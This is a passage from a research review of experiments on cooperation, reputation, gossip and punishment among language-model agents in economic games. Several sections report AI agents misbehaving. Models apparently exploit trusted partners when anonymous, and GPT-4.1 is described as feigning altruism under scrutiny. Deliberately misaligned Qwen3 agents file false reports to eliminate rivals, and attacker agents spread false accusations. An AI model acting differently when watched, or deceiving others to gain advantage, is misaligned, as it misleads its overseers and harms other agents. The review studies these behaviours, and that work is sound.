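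Qwen's behaviour looks like a disposition to cooperate, at least in this game. Phi's is harder to interpret because the two versions of the game differed in more than whether the partner changed. With a fixed partner, both agents saw the full history. With changing partners, the agent had no history of its opponent and played against an agent with no memory. Phi may have cooperated more with changing partners simply because it no longer saw defections to retaliate against, which would be the same effect Liu and colleagues found.

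The results also appear to rest on a single run of 100 rounds for each model in each version. A cleaner test would show agents the same record and change only whether they will meet that partner again. CoopEval came closer, since its agents saw records both when partners stayed the same and when they rotated. Its generally stronger models did cooperate more with fixed partners.

### Forgiving a single defection

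A player can forgive a defection at once or only after the partner has cooperated again. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines forgivingness as the share of a partner's defections that a player answers with cooperation in the next round. Tit-for-tat scores zero on this measure, although it resumes cooperation as soon as the partner does. Grim trigger also scores zero, because it never cooperates again after a defection.

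*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment in which GPT-4 was told it would play ten rounds with a partner. The partner defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, even when the researchers changed the labels, the order of the options and the cover story.

GPT-4 earned 90 points by refusing to forgive. Forgiving would have earned it 72, because mutual cooperation earned 8 points a round and exploiting a cooperator earned 10. But GPT-4 wasn't simply maximizing its points. Against a partner that always cooperated, it cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, when it could have earned 100 by defecting throughout. The two results match grim trigger.

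GPT-4 played differently depending on what it was told about its partner. When told in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round, which maximizes its points. When told instead that players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after the partner's defection. People respond to this information in the same way.

The older models that Fontana and colleagues tested in *Nicer Than Humans* were more forgiving. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated when the partner seldom defected, while Llama 3 behaved more like grim trigger. But a random partner doesn't respond to the player's moves, so forgiving it can never raise the player's score. These results are therefore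 better evidence of the models' habits than of their skill at restoring cooperation.

In a more recent experiment, an agent retaliated briefly and then resumed cooperating. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose an amount, and their joint profit was highest when both chose 3.75. The experimenters made one agent raise its amount to 5.625 in round 6, and the other responded with 5. When they then made the first agent drop to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75 at once. Dropping to 2.5 was a costly concession, however, so this doesn't show that returning to 3.75 would have been enough to restore cooperation.

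In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) described a finished round of the prisoner's dilemma to two copies of a model, let each copy apologize, showed each the other's message and asked for their next moves. When one copy had defected while the other cooperated, and the defector then apologized, the other cooperated again in the next round 76% of the time with Claude Opus 4.8, 66% with GPT-5.5, 46% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21% with Mistral Large 3.

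Most of these models forgave far more readily than GPT-4 did, but apologies may account for some of the difference. Claude's victims cooperated only 46% of the time when the offender had not apologized. This doesn't prove that apologies increase cooperation, because the model chose when to apologize. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized after almost every defection, so they provided too few cases without an apology for a comparison.

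Ufeoshi and colleagues also tested whether one more round of history changes the response. When two Mistral agents knew only that the second had just exploited the first, all 30 trials ended in mutual defection, even though both agents had apologized. When they also saw an earlier round, 103 of 480 trials ended in mutual cooperation, and in almost all of these, both agents had cooperated in the earlier round.

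## Experiments on reputation and on being seen

An agent that meets a stranger has no past rounds with them to learn from, but it may know how the stranger has treated others and whether others will learn what it does. In a single round, a purely selfish agent should ignore the stranger's reputation and cooperate only if being seen cooperating will benefit it later. Jung and colleagues found nearly the reverse in SODE, where agents responded strongly to a stranger's reputation and only weakly to being seen.

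In these single-round trials, the agent saw the stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, and recent moves. In half of the 1,000 trials, the agent also read a notice that its move would be public and would change its score by one point. In the other half, its move was anonymous. The table shows the differences in cooperation in percentage points. Scores of +3 or more count as high, and scores of −3 or less count as low. Instruction-tuned models are trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length.

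| | Reasoning models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| **High-scoring partner minus low-scoring partner** | 53 | 37 |
| **Public move minus anonymous move** | 12 | 4 |

The agents' response to reputation doesn't fit their incentives. With these payoffs, defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, so a partner's good reputation should, if anything, make anonymous defection more tempting. An agent that wants a good score should also cooperate with known defectors, because image scoring rewards cooperation regardless of the partner's reputation. The agents' preference for cooperating with reputable partners looks more like the human rule of being kind to kind people. These trials can't show whether the models have a disposition to follow that rule or reproduce it from the many texts that recommend it.

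The weak response to being seen is easier to justify, because a selfish agent could reasonably ignore the notice. The notice mentioned future opponents, but the agent played only one round, and the sample prompt doesn't offer points for a good score.

In the anonymous trials, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models exploit highly trustworthy partners when nobody will find out. That would fit the payoffs, but there were only about 45 anonymous trials at each score, so such a small difference could be chance. All five models are also openly available and small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

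### Reputation against what the partner does

Larger and newer models respond to reputation too, but much less than to how the partner plays. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The prompt described each partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown, supposedly based on a questionnaire. The models cooperated in 62% of rounds with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive. They cooperated in 91% of rounds with partners that played generously and 18% with extortionate ones, which exploit the other player and cooperate just often enough to keep them cooperating.

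In a repeated game, even a selfish agent can use reputation to predict whether a partner will return its cooperation. Some of the models' explanations suggest they used it this way. In one game, Claude defected in the first round against a partner with a competitive reputation, saw the partner cooperate, and then cooperated in the second round as an "olive branch". Gemini did the same in another game and mentioned the 19 rounds still to come.

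In the last round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does, so a model has no need to predict the partner's move. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in that round and Claude always cooperated, whatever the partner's reputation. Gemini always cooperated when the reputation was good. When it was bad, Gemini cooperated more if the pictures of the partner's face shown after each round had expressed cooperative emotions. Neither the reputation nor the face could change Gemini's payoff from defecting, so it was responding to social cues rather than incentives.

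What an agent knows about an individual can also conflict with that individual's group label. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents in two arbitrarily named groups and had them divide points among one another for ten rounds. Each agent then made single decisions in which it could keep ten points or share them between a member of its own group and an outsider. In one version, Chen scripted the history so that the group member had always been stingy to the agent and the outsider had always been generous. Eleven of fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, by as much as 8.9 points, while the four smallest gave more to their own group.

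That is direct reciprocity, because the record covered how each candidate had treated the agent itself. Chen also tested how agents react to misconduct that had not targeted them. When a member of an agent's group was caught cheating, 14 of the 15 models gave that member nothing but barely changed how they treated the rest of the group.

Self-interest doesn't explain any of this giving, because nobody could repay it. Chen argues that the agents copy the conduct they have observed. After a scripted history in which each group favoured its own members, GPT-6 Astra gave its own side 5.6 points more than the other. After one in which its group had favoured the outsiders, it gave its own side 6.7 points less. In live play, it split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. This doesn't establish a disposition towards fairness, because the even splits were self-perpetuating. Agents that all open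 with an even split see only even splits from then on.

Claude Opus 5.5 fits this account less well. It copied generosity towards outsiders, giving them 3.2 points more after the second kind of history, but favoured its own group by only 0.8 points after the first. So this model seems to have some disposition against favouritism, though what it observes also affects it.

### Groups in which everyone sees who contributes

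Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested visibility in 108 public goods sessions. Each session had ten members, who started with 10 tokens and played ten rounds. In every round, each member chose what share of their tokens to contribute. The software tripled the pot and divided it equally, so each contributed token returned 0.3 to its contributor. Between sessions, the researchers varied four things:

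- the model, which was GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3
- whether agents saw each member's contribution or only the group's average
- whether the prompt announced ten rounds or an indefinite game
- whether none, one or two of the members were simple programs that always contributed everything

The statistical analysis used DeepSeek. In its baseline, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Showing individual contributions stopped this decline, and so did adding one unconditional contributor. With two unconditional contributors, contributions rose slightly.

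Hu and colleagues attribute the effect of visibility to social pressure. Showing individual contributions does let agents know that others will see what they give, but it also shows them what each of the others gave. Seeing that several members gave generously, which an average can hide, might lead an agent to contribute more even if being seen had no effect on it. SODE avoided this problem by varying the partner's record and the agent's own visibility separately.

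The decline in contributions that visibility prevented may also be unusual. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran public goods games with eleven models and found that contributions fell in only one. They rose in seven and ended where they began in three.

The rules of Hu and colleagues' game also gave selfish agents a reason to contribute that was unrelated to being seen. Members carried their wealth from one round to the next, so making the others richer increased what those others could contribute later. Suppose the other nine steadily contribute 55% of their wealth, roughly the opening rate in the experiment. An agent that contributes one extra token loses 0.7 in that round. The others each gain 0.3 and contribute part of it in the next round, which reduces the agent's loss to about 0.25. One round later, the agent is about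 0.6 ahead. If the others contribute at this rate, withholding leaves an agent better off only in the last two rounds, so high contributions earlier in the game are weak evidence of either social pressure or goodwill.

### Did the agents learn a norm?

After the tenth round, each agent played a single round with nine strangers, with no record of past contributions and no unconditional contributors. It kept only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Agents from groups with unconditional contributors did not give significantly more than agents from other groups. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without internalising a norm of cooperation.

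The test supports only the narrower conclusion that ten rounds among generous partners did not reliably make agents more generous to strangers. Playing a game doesn't alter a model's parameters, so a norm could carry over only if the summary mentioned it. Beliefs about the old group also help little in predicting what nine strangers will do. The incentives had changed too, because with only one round to play, a contributed token could never return more than 0.3. Even someone who sincerely believed in contributing when others do might give little to people they knew nothing about. A better test would start a new repeated game with strangers, let the agents keep their full record, and put human volunteers through the same steps for comparison.

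How much agents gave to strangers depended more on which model they ran on than on their experience. Gemini remained generous, DeepSeek gave about 4 of its 10 tokens and GPT-4.1 gave very little. These differences persisted when the partners and the number of rounds changed, so they look like dispositions of the models. However, all the games were public goods games.

GPT-4.1 departed from its usual pattern in one condition. When contributions were public and two members always gave everything, it contributed more than it expected others to, and it later gave more to the strangers as well. Hu and colleagues call this a "chameleon" effect and argue that the model was feigning altruism under scrutiny. The extra giving to strangers counts against their explanation, because an agent that was only feigning had little reason to continue once its old audience had gone. It also appears in only one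 of the many combinations of conditions they analysed and may be due to chance. They also suggest that training has taught the model to seek approval, but the experiment does not separate the effect of being seen by other players from the effect of suspecting that researchers are watching.

### How reputations form without a scorekeeper

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave agents a short factual record and let them interpret it, whereas in most of these experiments the researchers supplied a score, a label or a scripted history. Twelve agents took turns as donor and recipient, never meeting the same partner twice. Donors could give any share of their resources, and recipients received double that amount. A donor saw what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that earlier partner had given before that, and so on, going back up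 to three rounds.

Each agent wrote a strategy before play began. After twelve rounds, the richest six survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations, and every population consisted of copies of a single model. The researchers ran the experiment five times for each of three models, all now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three runs but not in the other two. GPT-4o's resources declined over the generations in all five runs, while some of Gemini 1.5 Flash's populations improved and then collapsed.

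Average donations in the first generation were 50%, 53% and 54% in Claude's successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that populations starting below some threshold are bound to fail. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern fits the theory that both cooperation and universal defection can sustain themselves, with the outcome depending on what agents expect of one another. The runs also show that two populations of the same model, under the same rules, can end up behaving in opposite ways.

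The strategies became more elaborate over time. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent opened by giving 62%. After that, it gave 19% plus a weighted average of the donations in the record. The recipient's own donation carried 76% of the weight, that of the recipient's last partner carried 19%, and the one before carried 5%. If everyone in the record had given 62%, the recipient would get 81%. A recipient who had given nothing would get 25%. A GPT-4o agent from the tenth generation opened by giving only 6%.

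When donors saw only the recipient's own last donation, Claude improved less and Gemini did not improve. Longer records therefore seem to have helped, whereas Tewolde and colleagues found less cooperation with their fuller version of reputation. The agent with the Claude strategy above appears to have used the older entries to estimate how generous the population was, a possibility that Vallinder and Hughes also raise. For any given donation by the recipient, it gives less if the recipient's last partner had been stingy. The standing rule requires the opposite, because it excuses a recipient who refused to help someone stingy. Longer records may also have helped by letting other agents follow that rule. Vallinder and Hughes's other examples might differ from this one, but complex rules alone are not evidence that agents distinguish justified refusals from selfish ones.

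### Gossip

Vallinder and Hughes's agents could trust the record because the software kept it. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, agents had to rely on messages that recipients posted about donors, because nobody else saw what had happened. Each message had one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism.

Without messages, refusals stay secret, so a selfish donor should always refuse. In the endless game, six of the eight models refused in every round, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time. With messages, all eight gave most of the time, though the results for Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and Gemini varied a lot from run to run.

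Gossip informs donors about recipients and also makes the donors' own conduct known to others. The experiments with different discount factors help to separate these effects. When future payoffs had almost no weight, donors could still read messages about recipients, but they had little to gain from a good reputation. Since o4-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning then almost stopped giving, they must have given before because of the future benefits of a good reputation. The response to being seen was far stronger here than in SODE, where the models were smaller and the agents had no later rounds in which to benefit.

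The theory behind these results assumes that recipients report truthfully, although a selfish recipient gains nothing directly by doing so. Most models praised donors who gave. When a donor refused, reasoning models mainly criticised the donor, while the others mainly posted neutral comments, which do less to warn the next donor. Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers who always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers. The regular agents compared the messages with their own experience and gave less to the attackers as the evidence built up.

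The wording of the messages also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a 0 or a 1 and gave the agents no agreed meaning for either, cooperation dropped sharply. When they specified that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models still cooperated less than with full messages. The writer of a full message can state what the donor did and whether they consider it acceptable, so readers don't have to infer the standard.

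*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes a system in which each agent forms its own opinion of every agent it meets, revises it after later encounters, and decides after each encounter whether to gossip. A listener combines the gossip with its previous opinion. Because there is no public log, two agents can hold opposite views of a third, which matters a great deal for some ways of judging conduct.

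### Language models as judges

If agents or people rely on language models to judge conduct, the models' standards will affect whether cooperation is worthwhile. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. The models were told whether the other person had a good or bad reputation and had to call the potential helper good or bad. Nearly all of them approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing one. They differed in how they judged helping or refusing people with bad reputations, where theorists distinguish four norms.

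Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 in which everyone judged by the same norm and imitated whichever strategies earned the most. Helping gave the recipient five times what it cost the donor, and everyone agreed on each person's reputation. These were the results:

| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern judging** | bad | good | 96% |
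| **Simple standing** | good | good | 75% |
| **Image scoring** | good | bad | 51% |
| **Shunning** | bad | bad | 24% |

Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer and larger ones tended to be closer to standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

The ranking changes when observers form their own opinions. Suppose two observers disagree about a recipient, and a donor helps that recipient. Under stern judging, the observer who thinks the recipient is good will approve of the donor, and the other will disapprove. They now disagree about the donor too, and the disagreement spreads with each new interaction. Under image scoring, they would agree about the donor because the recipient's reputation is ignored. In simulations with private opinions, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3's norm but remained moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's,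 which was close to image scoring. A model that judges well in a marketplace with public ratings could therefore be a poor choice for agents that each keep their own notes.

Judging players is harder in groups, because a contributor to a common pot can't exclude a free-rider from it. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied three-player public goods games and found a rule that keeps cooperation stable even when cooperating brings little benefit. Under this rule, which they summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt", a player in good standing should contribute if both others have good reputations and withhold if exactly one has a bad reputation. Observers should approve of both choices.

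They then asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve or disapprove of moves in this game, repeating each question 50 times. The models approved of almost any cooperation and disapproved of almost any defection, much as in image scoring. When the researchers explained that some defections may be justified, the models became more willing to approve of defecting against two bad players, but they approved of defecting in only a minority of cases when the group had exactly one bad player. Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving" and warn that free-riders could invade a population that relies on the models' judgments.

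The models are lenient only towards players who help free-riders and harsh on those who refuse, so to keep their approval an agent has to go on contributing to a pot that a free-rider shares. How much harm this does depends on the game. When the pot is multiplied by 2, Wei and colleagues find 656 stable cooperative combinations of norm and strategy, of which only 128 follow their rule. The others fail when the multiplier drops to 1.1. They also cite earlier research in which cooperation survived under image scoring in three-player games if players contributed only when both others had good reputations.

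Strict judging can leave almost everyone with a bad reputation. This happens in 12 of the 128 combinations that follow the rule if too few players start with good reputations. Under these norms, players with bad reputations can recover only in groups that have become rare, or cannot recover at all.

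## Experiments on the power to punish

A self-interested agent contributes to a common pot if others are likely to punish free-riding, but leaves the punishing to them, so the power to punish may go unused. It can also fail to produce cooperation if agents punish the wrong players, or if the punished players don't change their behavior. Experiments on language models give the best evidence for agents punishing the wrong players. Willingness to punish varies widely between models, and very few experiments have tested how punished agents respond.

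### Choosing a group that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted a 2006 experiment that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first joined either a sanctioning group, whose members could punish and reward one another, or a group without sanctions. It then chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's pot, which the software multiplied by 1.6 and divided among the group's members. Every agent also had 20 more tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could use to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

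If nobody punishes, each agent earns 52 tokens a round when everyone contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes. With all seven agents in the sanctioning group, a lone free-rider gains about 15 tokens, and one punishment token from each of the other six takes 18 away from it. In the table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer. The last five rows show reasoning models.

| | Tokens contributed | Chose sanctioning group | Free-riding | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
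|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | near 0% by the end | 1.66 | not given |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
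| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort these models, all now old, into four patterns. The four models without long reasoning became increasingly cooperative. o1-mini increasingly defected, leaving the sanctioning group and ending with contributions near zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini gave about ten tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperation and defection, but this "unstable" pattern has the weakest evidence because the budget allowed only one run of each.

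Llama matched people's contributions and, like them, settled in the sanctioning group. People reached this outcome mainly by punishing, while every model rewarded more than it punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt for this reason that the models understand deterrence. But Llama and DeepSeek had no free-riders to punish, so their low ratios of punishment to reward don't show that they were unwilling to punish. GPT-4o is a clearer case of unwillingness, since its agents contributed less than 15 tokens almost half of the time and practically never punished one another for it.

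The ratios also don't show how much punishment there was. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, but a punishment token destroys four, counting the one spent. The average payoff should therefore equal 40, plus 0.6 for each token contributed, minus 4 for each token spent on punishment. GPT-4o's payoff is almost exactly what its contributions alone would give. Llama's is 4.4 tokens lower than its contributions would give, so its agents each spent about one token a round on punishment. High-effort o3-mini's agents each lost an average of 10.6 tokens a round to punishment. They would have earned more if none of them had contributed or punished.

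### Whether the threat changes contributions

Agents that already meant to contribute may prefer the sanctioning group, so high contributions there do not show that the threat of punishment worked. In one explanation, o1-mini said it gave nothing in the group without sanctions because nobody there could enforce cooperation, which fits incentive tracking. The four cooperative models gave fostering cooperation as a reason for 91.5% of their contributions, and avoiding punishment or retaliation as a reason for only 13.5%.

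Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also varied how many tokens a punishment removed and how many the punisher had to spend. Llama contributed 18.8 tokens when a punishment token removed one token instead of three, and 18.5 when punishing took three tokens instead of one. This is weak evidence that Llama is disposed to contribute, because an agent trying to avoid punishment had reason to contribute in every version. Even when each token spent removed only one, six agents spending three tokens each could have cancelled a free-rider's gain. o1-mini contributed 6.1 tokens with the weaker punishment and 3.3 when punishing took more tokens. Each figure comes from a single run, and o1-mini's results under the usual settings varied by far more than the difference between its two figures.

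A better test is to run the same game with and without a punishment stage, as Teo did with the Qwen 2.5 models in the four-player public goods game described earlier. After seeing the contributions, each agent could pay one token to remove three from another player. The table gives contributions in the last of ten rounds. The final column shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token contributed, so a positive number means that agents punished contributors more than free-riders.

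| | Without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 3.0 | 15.2 | not given |
| **Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters** | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| **1.5 billion** | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| **3 billion** | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| **7 billion** | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| **14 billion** | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| **32 billion** | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

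Punishment raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens and slightly lowered every model's. The models' contributions had not collapsed to begin with, so they had less room to rise, but that can't explain why they fell.

The agents may not have known that they could be punished. Teo's appendix is meant to reproduce every prompt, and none of its contribution prompts mentions that punishment will follow or any punishment the agent has already received. If agents saw only these prompts, their only clue would have been that they earned less than the contributions implied. The results would then be weak evidence about whether these models respond to a threat they understand.

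Teo also tested different names for the sanction (deduction, fee, points and punishment) while keeping its costs the same. No name consistently produced higher contributions, and the harsh word "punishment" did not reduce them. Teo concludes that the drop comes from the sanction's cost, not its name. But contributions varied widely and erratically with the name. The 14-billion-parameter model ended at 5.9 tokens with "points" and 10.7 with "punishment", a bigger gap than the punishment stage produced in any model. With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 16.0, slightly above its level without any sanction. Either the wording affects each model differently, or the results are so noisy that small drops mean little.

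### Whether agents will pay to punish

Agents often pay to punish unfairness even when they gain nothing by it. In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents judge how one player divided $30 with another. The judge received $10 and could give up part of it to wipe out the divider's share, which a selfish judge would never do.

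DeepSeek-V3 punished most often, rejecting unequal divisions almost regardless of the price. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as the 54 people who did the same task, and more often when the division was very unfair. Like people, they punished less when a division was fairer. Llama 3 punished often but responded less to fairness or price, and Qwen 2.5 rarely punished. However, the prompts gave each agent personality traits such as empathy and moral identity, so the agents may have been acting out a character. The results show that most of these models can play someone who pays to punish unfairness, but not that they would do so without such a prompt.

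Agents' willingness to punish depends partly on whether others can see it. In a simulation of an experiment where people trust punishers with more money, *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) found that agents punished 16 percentage points less often when their decision was private. Punishing in public can earn back its cost in this game, which gives a selfish agent a reason to punish only when others can see it. Some agents still punished in private, which needs another explanation, such as a disposition to punish or the personality in their prompt.

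In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed how to govern themselves, ten times in each of three environments. They proposed many penalties for the software or an overseer to impose, but never costly punishment, in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to punish another. An automated search for good rules did produce a costly punishment rule. The agents' preference is reasonable, because an overseer's penalty deters free-riders without giving agents a reason to leave the punishing to others. But agents left to organise themselves may not set up punishment that works without an overseer.

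### When agents punish the wrong players

Three of Teo's six models punished high contributors more than low ones. People sometimes do this too, often to get back at cooperators who punished them earlier. Revenge doesn't fit the models' behavior, because the punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to the punishment it gave in the next round, and in two of the three models the bias was already strong in round one, before anyone had been punished. The small models may have misread the task and used sanctions to reward high contributors. Teo treats the pattern as provisional because it changed with model size and with the name of the sanction. The largest model punished low contributors more, but it contributed no more than it did without punishment.

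Punishment can lower payoffs even when contributions rise. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) tested people on 360 versions of the public goods game and found that the effect of punishment on payoffs ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, four different models could punish one another, and letting them exchange messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average payoffs from 184 to 128 tokens. Since each contributed token adds to the group's total, only punishment can account for the fall. The paper attributes it to agents becoming targets for exploitation and punishment after signalling that they would cooperate. In a separate experiment, where agents first read lessons from an earlier game, one agent paid to punish a player who had given 10 tokens when others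 had given 12 to 15.

Misdirected punishment becomes more dangerous when the punisher benefits from it. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested agents that could report one another for breaking rules without losing anything themselves. A reported agent lost all its later rewards. The agents competed to promote products on social media, win users for a chatbot, or catch fish from a shared lake. Half were well-behaved copies of a Qwen3 model. In one version, the other half were copies of the same model that had been trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these games.

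In the social media and chatbot games, the badly trained agents filed many false reports, and some of them wrote about using reports to eliminate competitors. When the system removed every reported agent, it removed rule-abiding agents nearly as fast as rule-breakers. In the fishing game, the same model's reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. Removing any rival wins customers, but a fisher gains most by removing whoever is emptying the lake. Because the training was the same in all three games, this is good evidence that the agents were responding to incentives, although the games also differ in other ways. Even in the fishing game, agents prompted to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most agents were gone within three rounds.

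Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways to handle reports. The table shows the results with the badly trained agents. A score of 1 means the system is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores mean it removes more rule-breakers for each rule-abiding agent it removes.

| | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove every reported agent** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
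| **Check each report first** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| **Check, and remove anyone whose report fails** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| **Weight reports by the reporter's record** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| **The same, with growing penalties for false reports** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing people for a failed report deters liars but also removes honest agents who make a mistake, or whom the small model doing the checking wrongly disbelieves. The last method instead reduces the reporter's influence. After v confirmed and f rejected reports, an agent's reputation is

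(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how heavily false reports count. A new agent starts at two-thirds, which is just enough to trigger a check of whomever it reports. If k is 3, one rejected report halves its reputation to one-third, so it then needs another agent to make the same accusation. A second rejection halves it again. This method came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of game and type of bad agent. It was not always the best, and a clever agent could also try to deceive the checking model, which Ye and Steinhardt did not test.

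### Whether punished agents change

To find out whether punishment makes free-riders contribute more, an experimenter needs to compare what they contribute after being punished with what similar free-riders contribute after going unpunished. Average contributions aren't enough to tell. High-effort o3-mini free-rode in 30% of its choices despite heavy punishment, but its agents might have ignored the punishment, or it might have gone to agents who weren't free-riding.

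The closest evidence is on a milder sanction, bad ratings from other agents. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), 12 agents played a public goods game in groups of four and rated one another after each round. Bad ratings made an agent less likely to start a new group and could eventually exclude it. The rating system raised under-contributors' next contributions only slightly, with an estimated effect of 0.068, while group discussion added a further 0.390. Talking to free-riders therefore seems to work better than rating them badly. But the ratings took no tokens away, and the system excluded fewer than 1% of agents, so under-contributors faced little penalty. All four models tested were also small.

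The simulation in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) largely assumes its apparent finding that punishment reforms defectors. Eight Llama 3 agents ate out in groups that split the bill, where ordering the cheap meal counted as cooperation. Each agent's prompt assigned it a strategy. "Reluctant cooperators" order the expensive meal until someone punishes them and cooperate from then on. Some agents always cooperate and never punish. "Cooperator-punishers" always cooperate and punish defectors, and "moralists" also punish those who fail to punish.

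After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and copied that agent's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more the other agent had earned. This probability is 73% for an agent one point behind and 95% for an agent three points behind. When the researchers let the model choose the size of the punishment, reluctant cooperators took over in both starting populations. When punishing took 1 point from the punisher and 3 or 6 from the punished agent, the punishing strategies took their place.

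The simulation tests whether punishment makes defection unprofitable enough for the copying rule to eliminate it. It can't show whether agents would punish or react to punishment in these ways by choice, because the prompts told them whom to punish and how to react, and they followed those instructions accurately. The change from 3 to 6 had no consistent effect. In one population, moralists took over completely at 6 but shared the population with cooperator-punishers at 3, and in the other population the results were reversed. Once nobody defects, the two strategies earn the same and agents switch between them half the time, so which one wins is mostly luck. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran each version only once and call the results preliminary.

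### When one agent has more power

Agents with equal power can threaten one another. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested unequal power, but it varied the power to take from others, not the power to punish them. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120, which doubled after each round up to that limit. Taking $3 raised an agent's own payoff by 0.25 and lowered everyone else's by 0.75. In some games, one agent acted last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "boss" could take no more than anyone else, while a "king" could take everything that was left. The other agents had no way to punish a boss or a king.

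Of the six models with detailed results, five kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run when the agents were equal. Two did so with a boss, and only GPT-4o did so with a king. Many of these collapses hurt the king too, so they were not successful exploitation. As king, GPT-4o mini took 96% of what was left and destroyed the pool in the first round. The four agents earned 42 in total, compared with 1,032 when they had equal power. A selfish king earns far more by leaving enough for the pool to recover each round, then taking everything left in the last one. In runs where the pool survived, GPT-4o and o3 did much the same, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

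## Comparisons across models, payoffs and wordings

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini behaved differently as kings of a shared pool. This may reflect different dispositions, but a single game can't establish that. Even a tendency that holds across many games may disappear in the model's next version, so an upgraded agent may not behave as it did before.

### Twenty-five models in the same games

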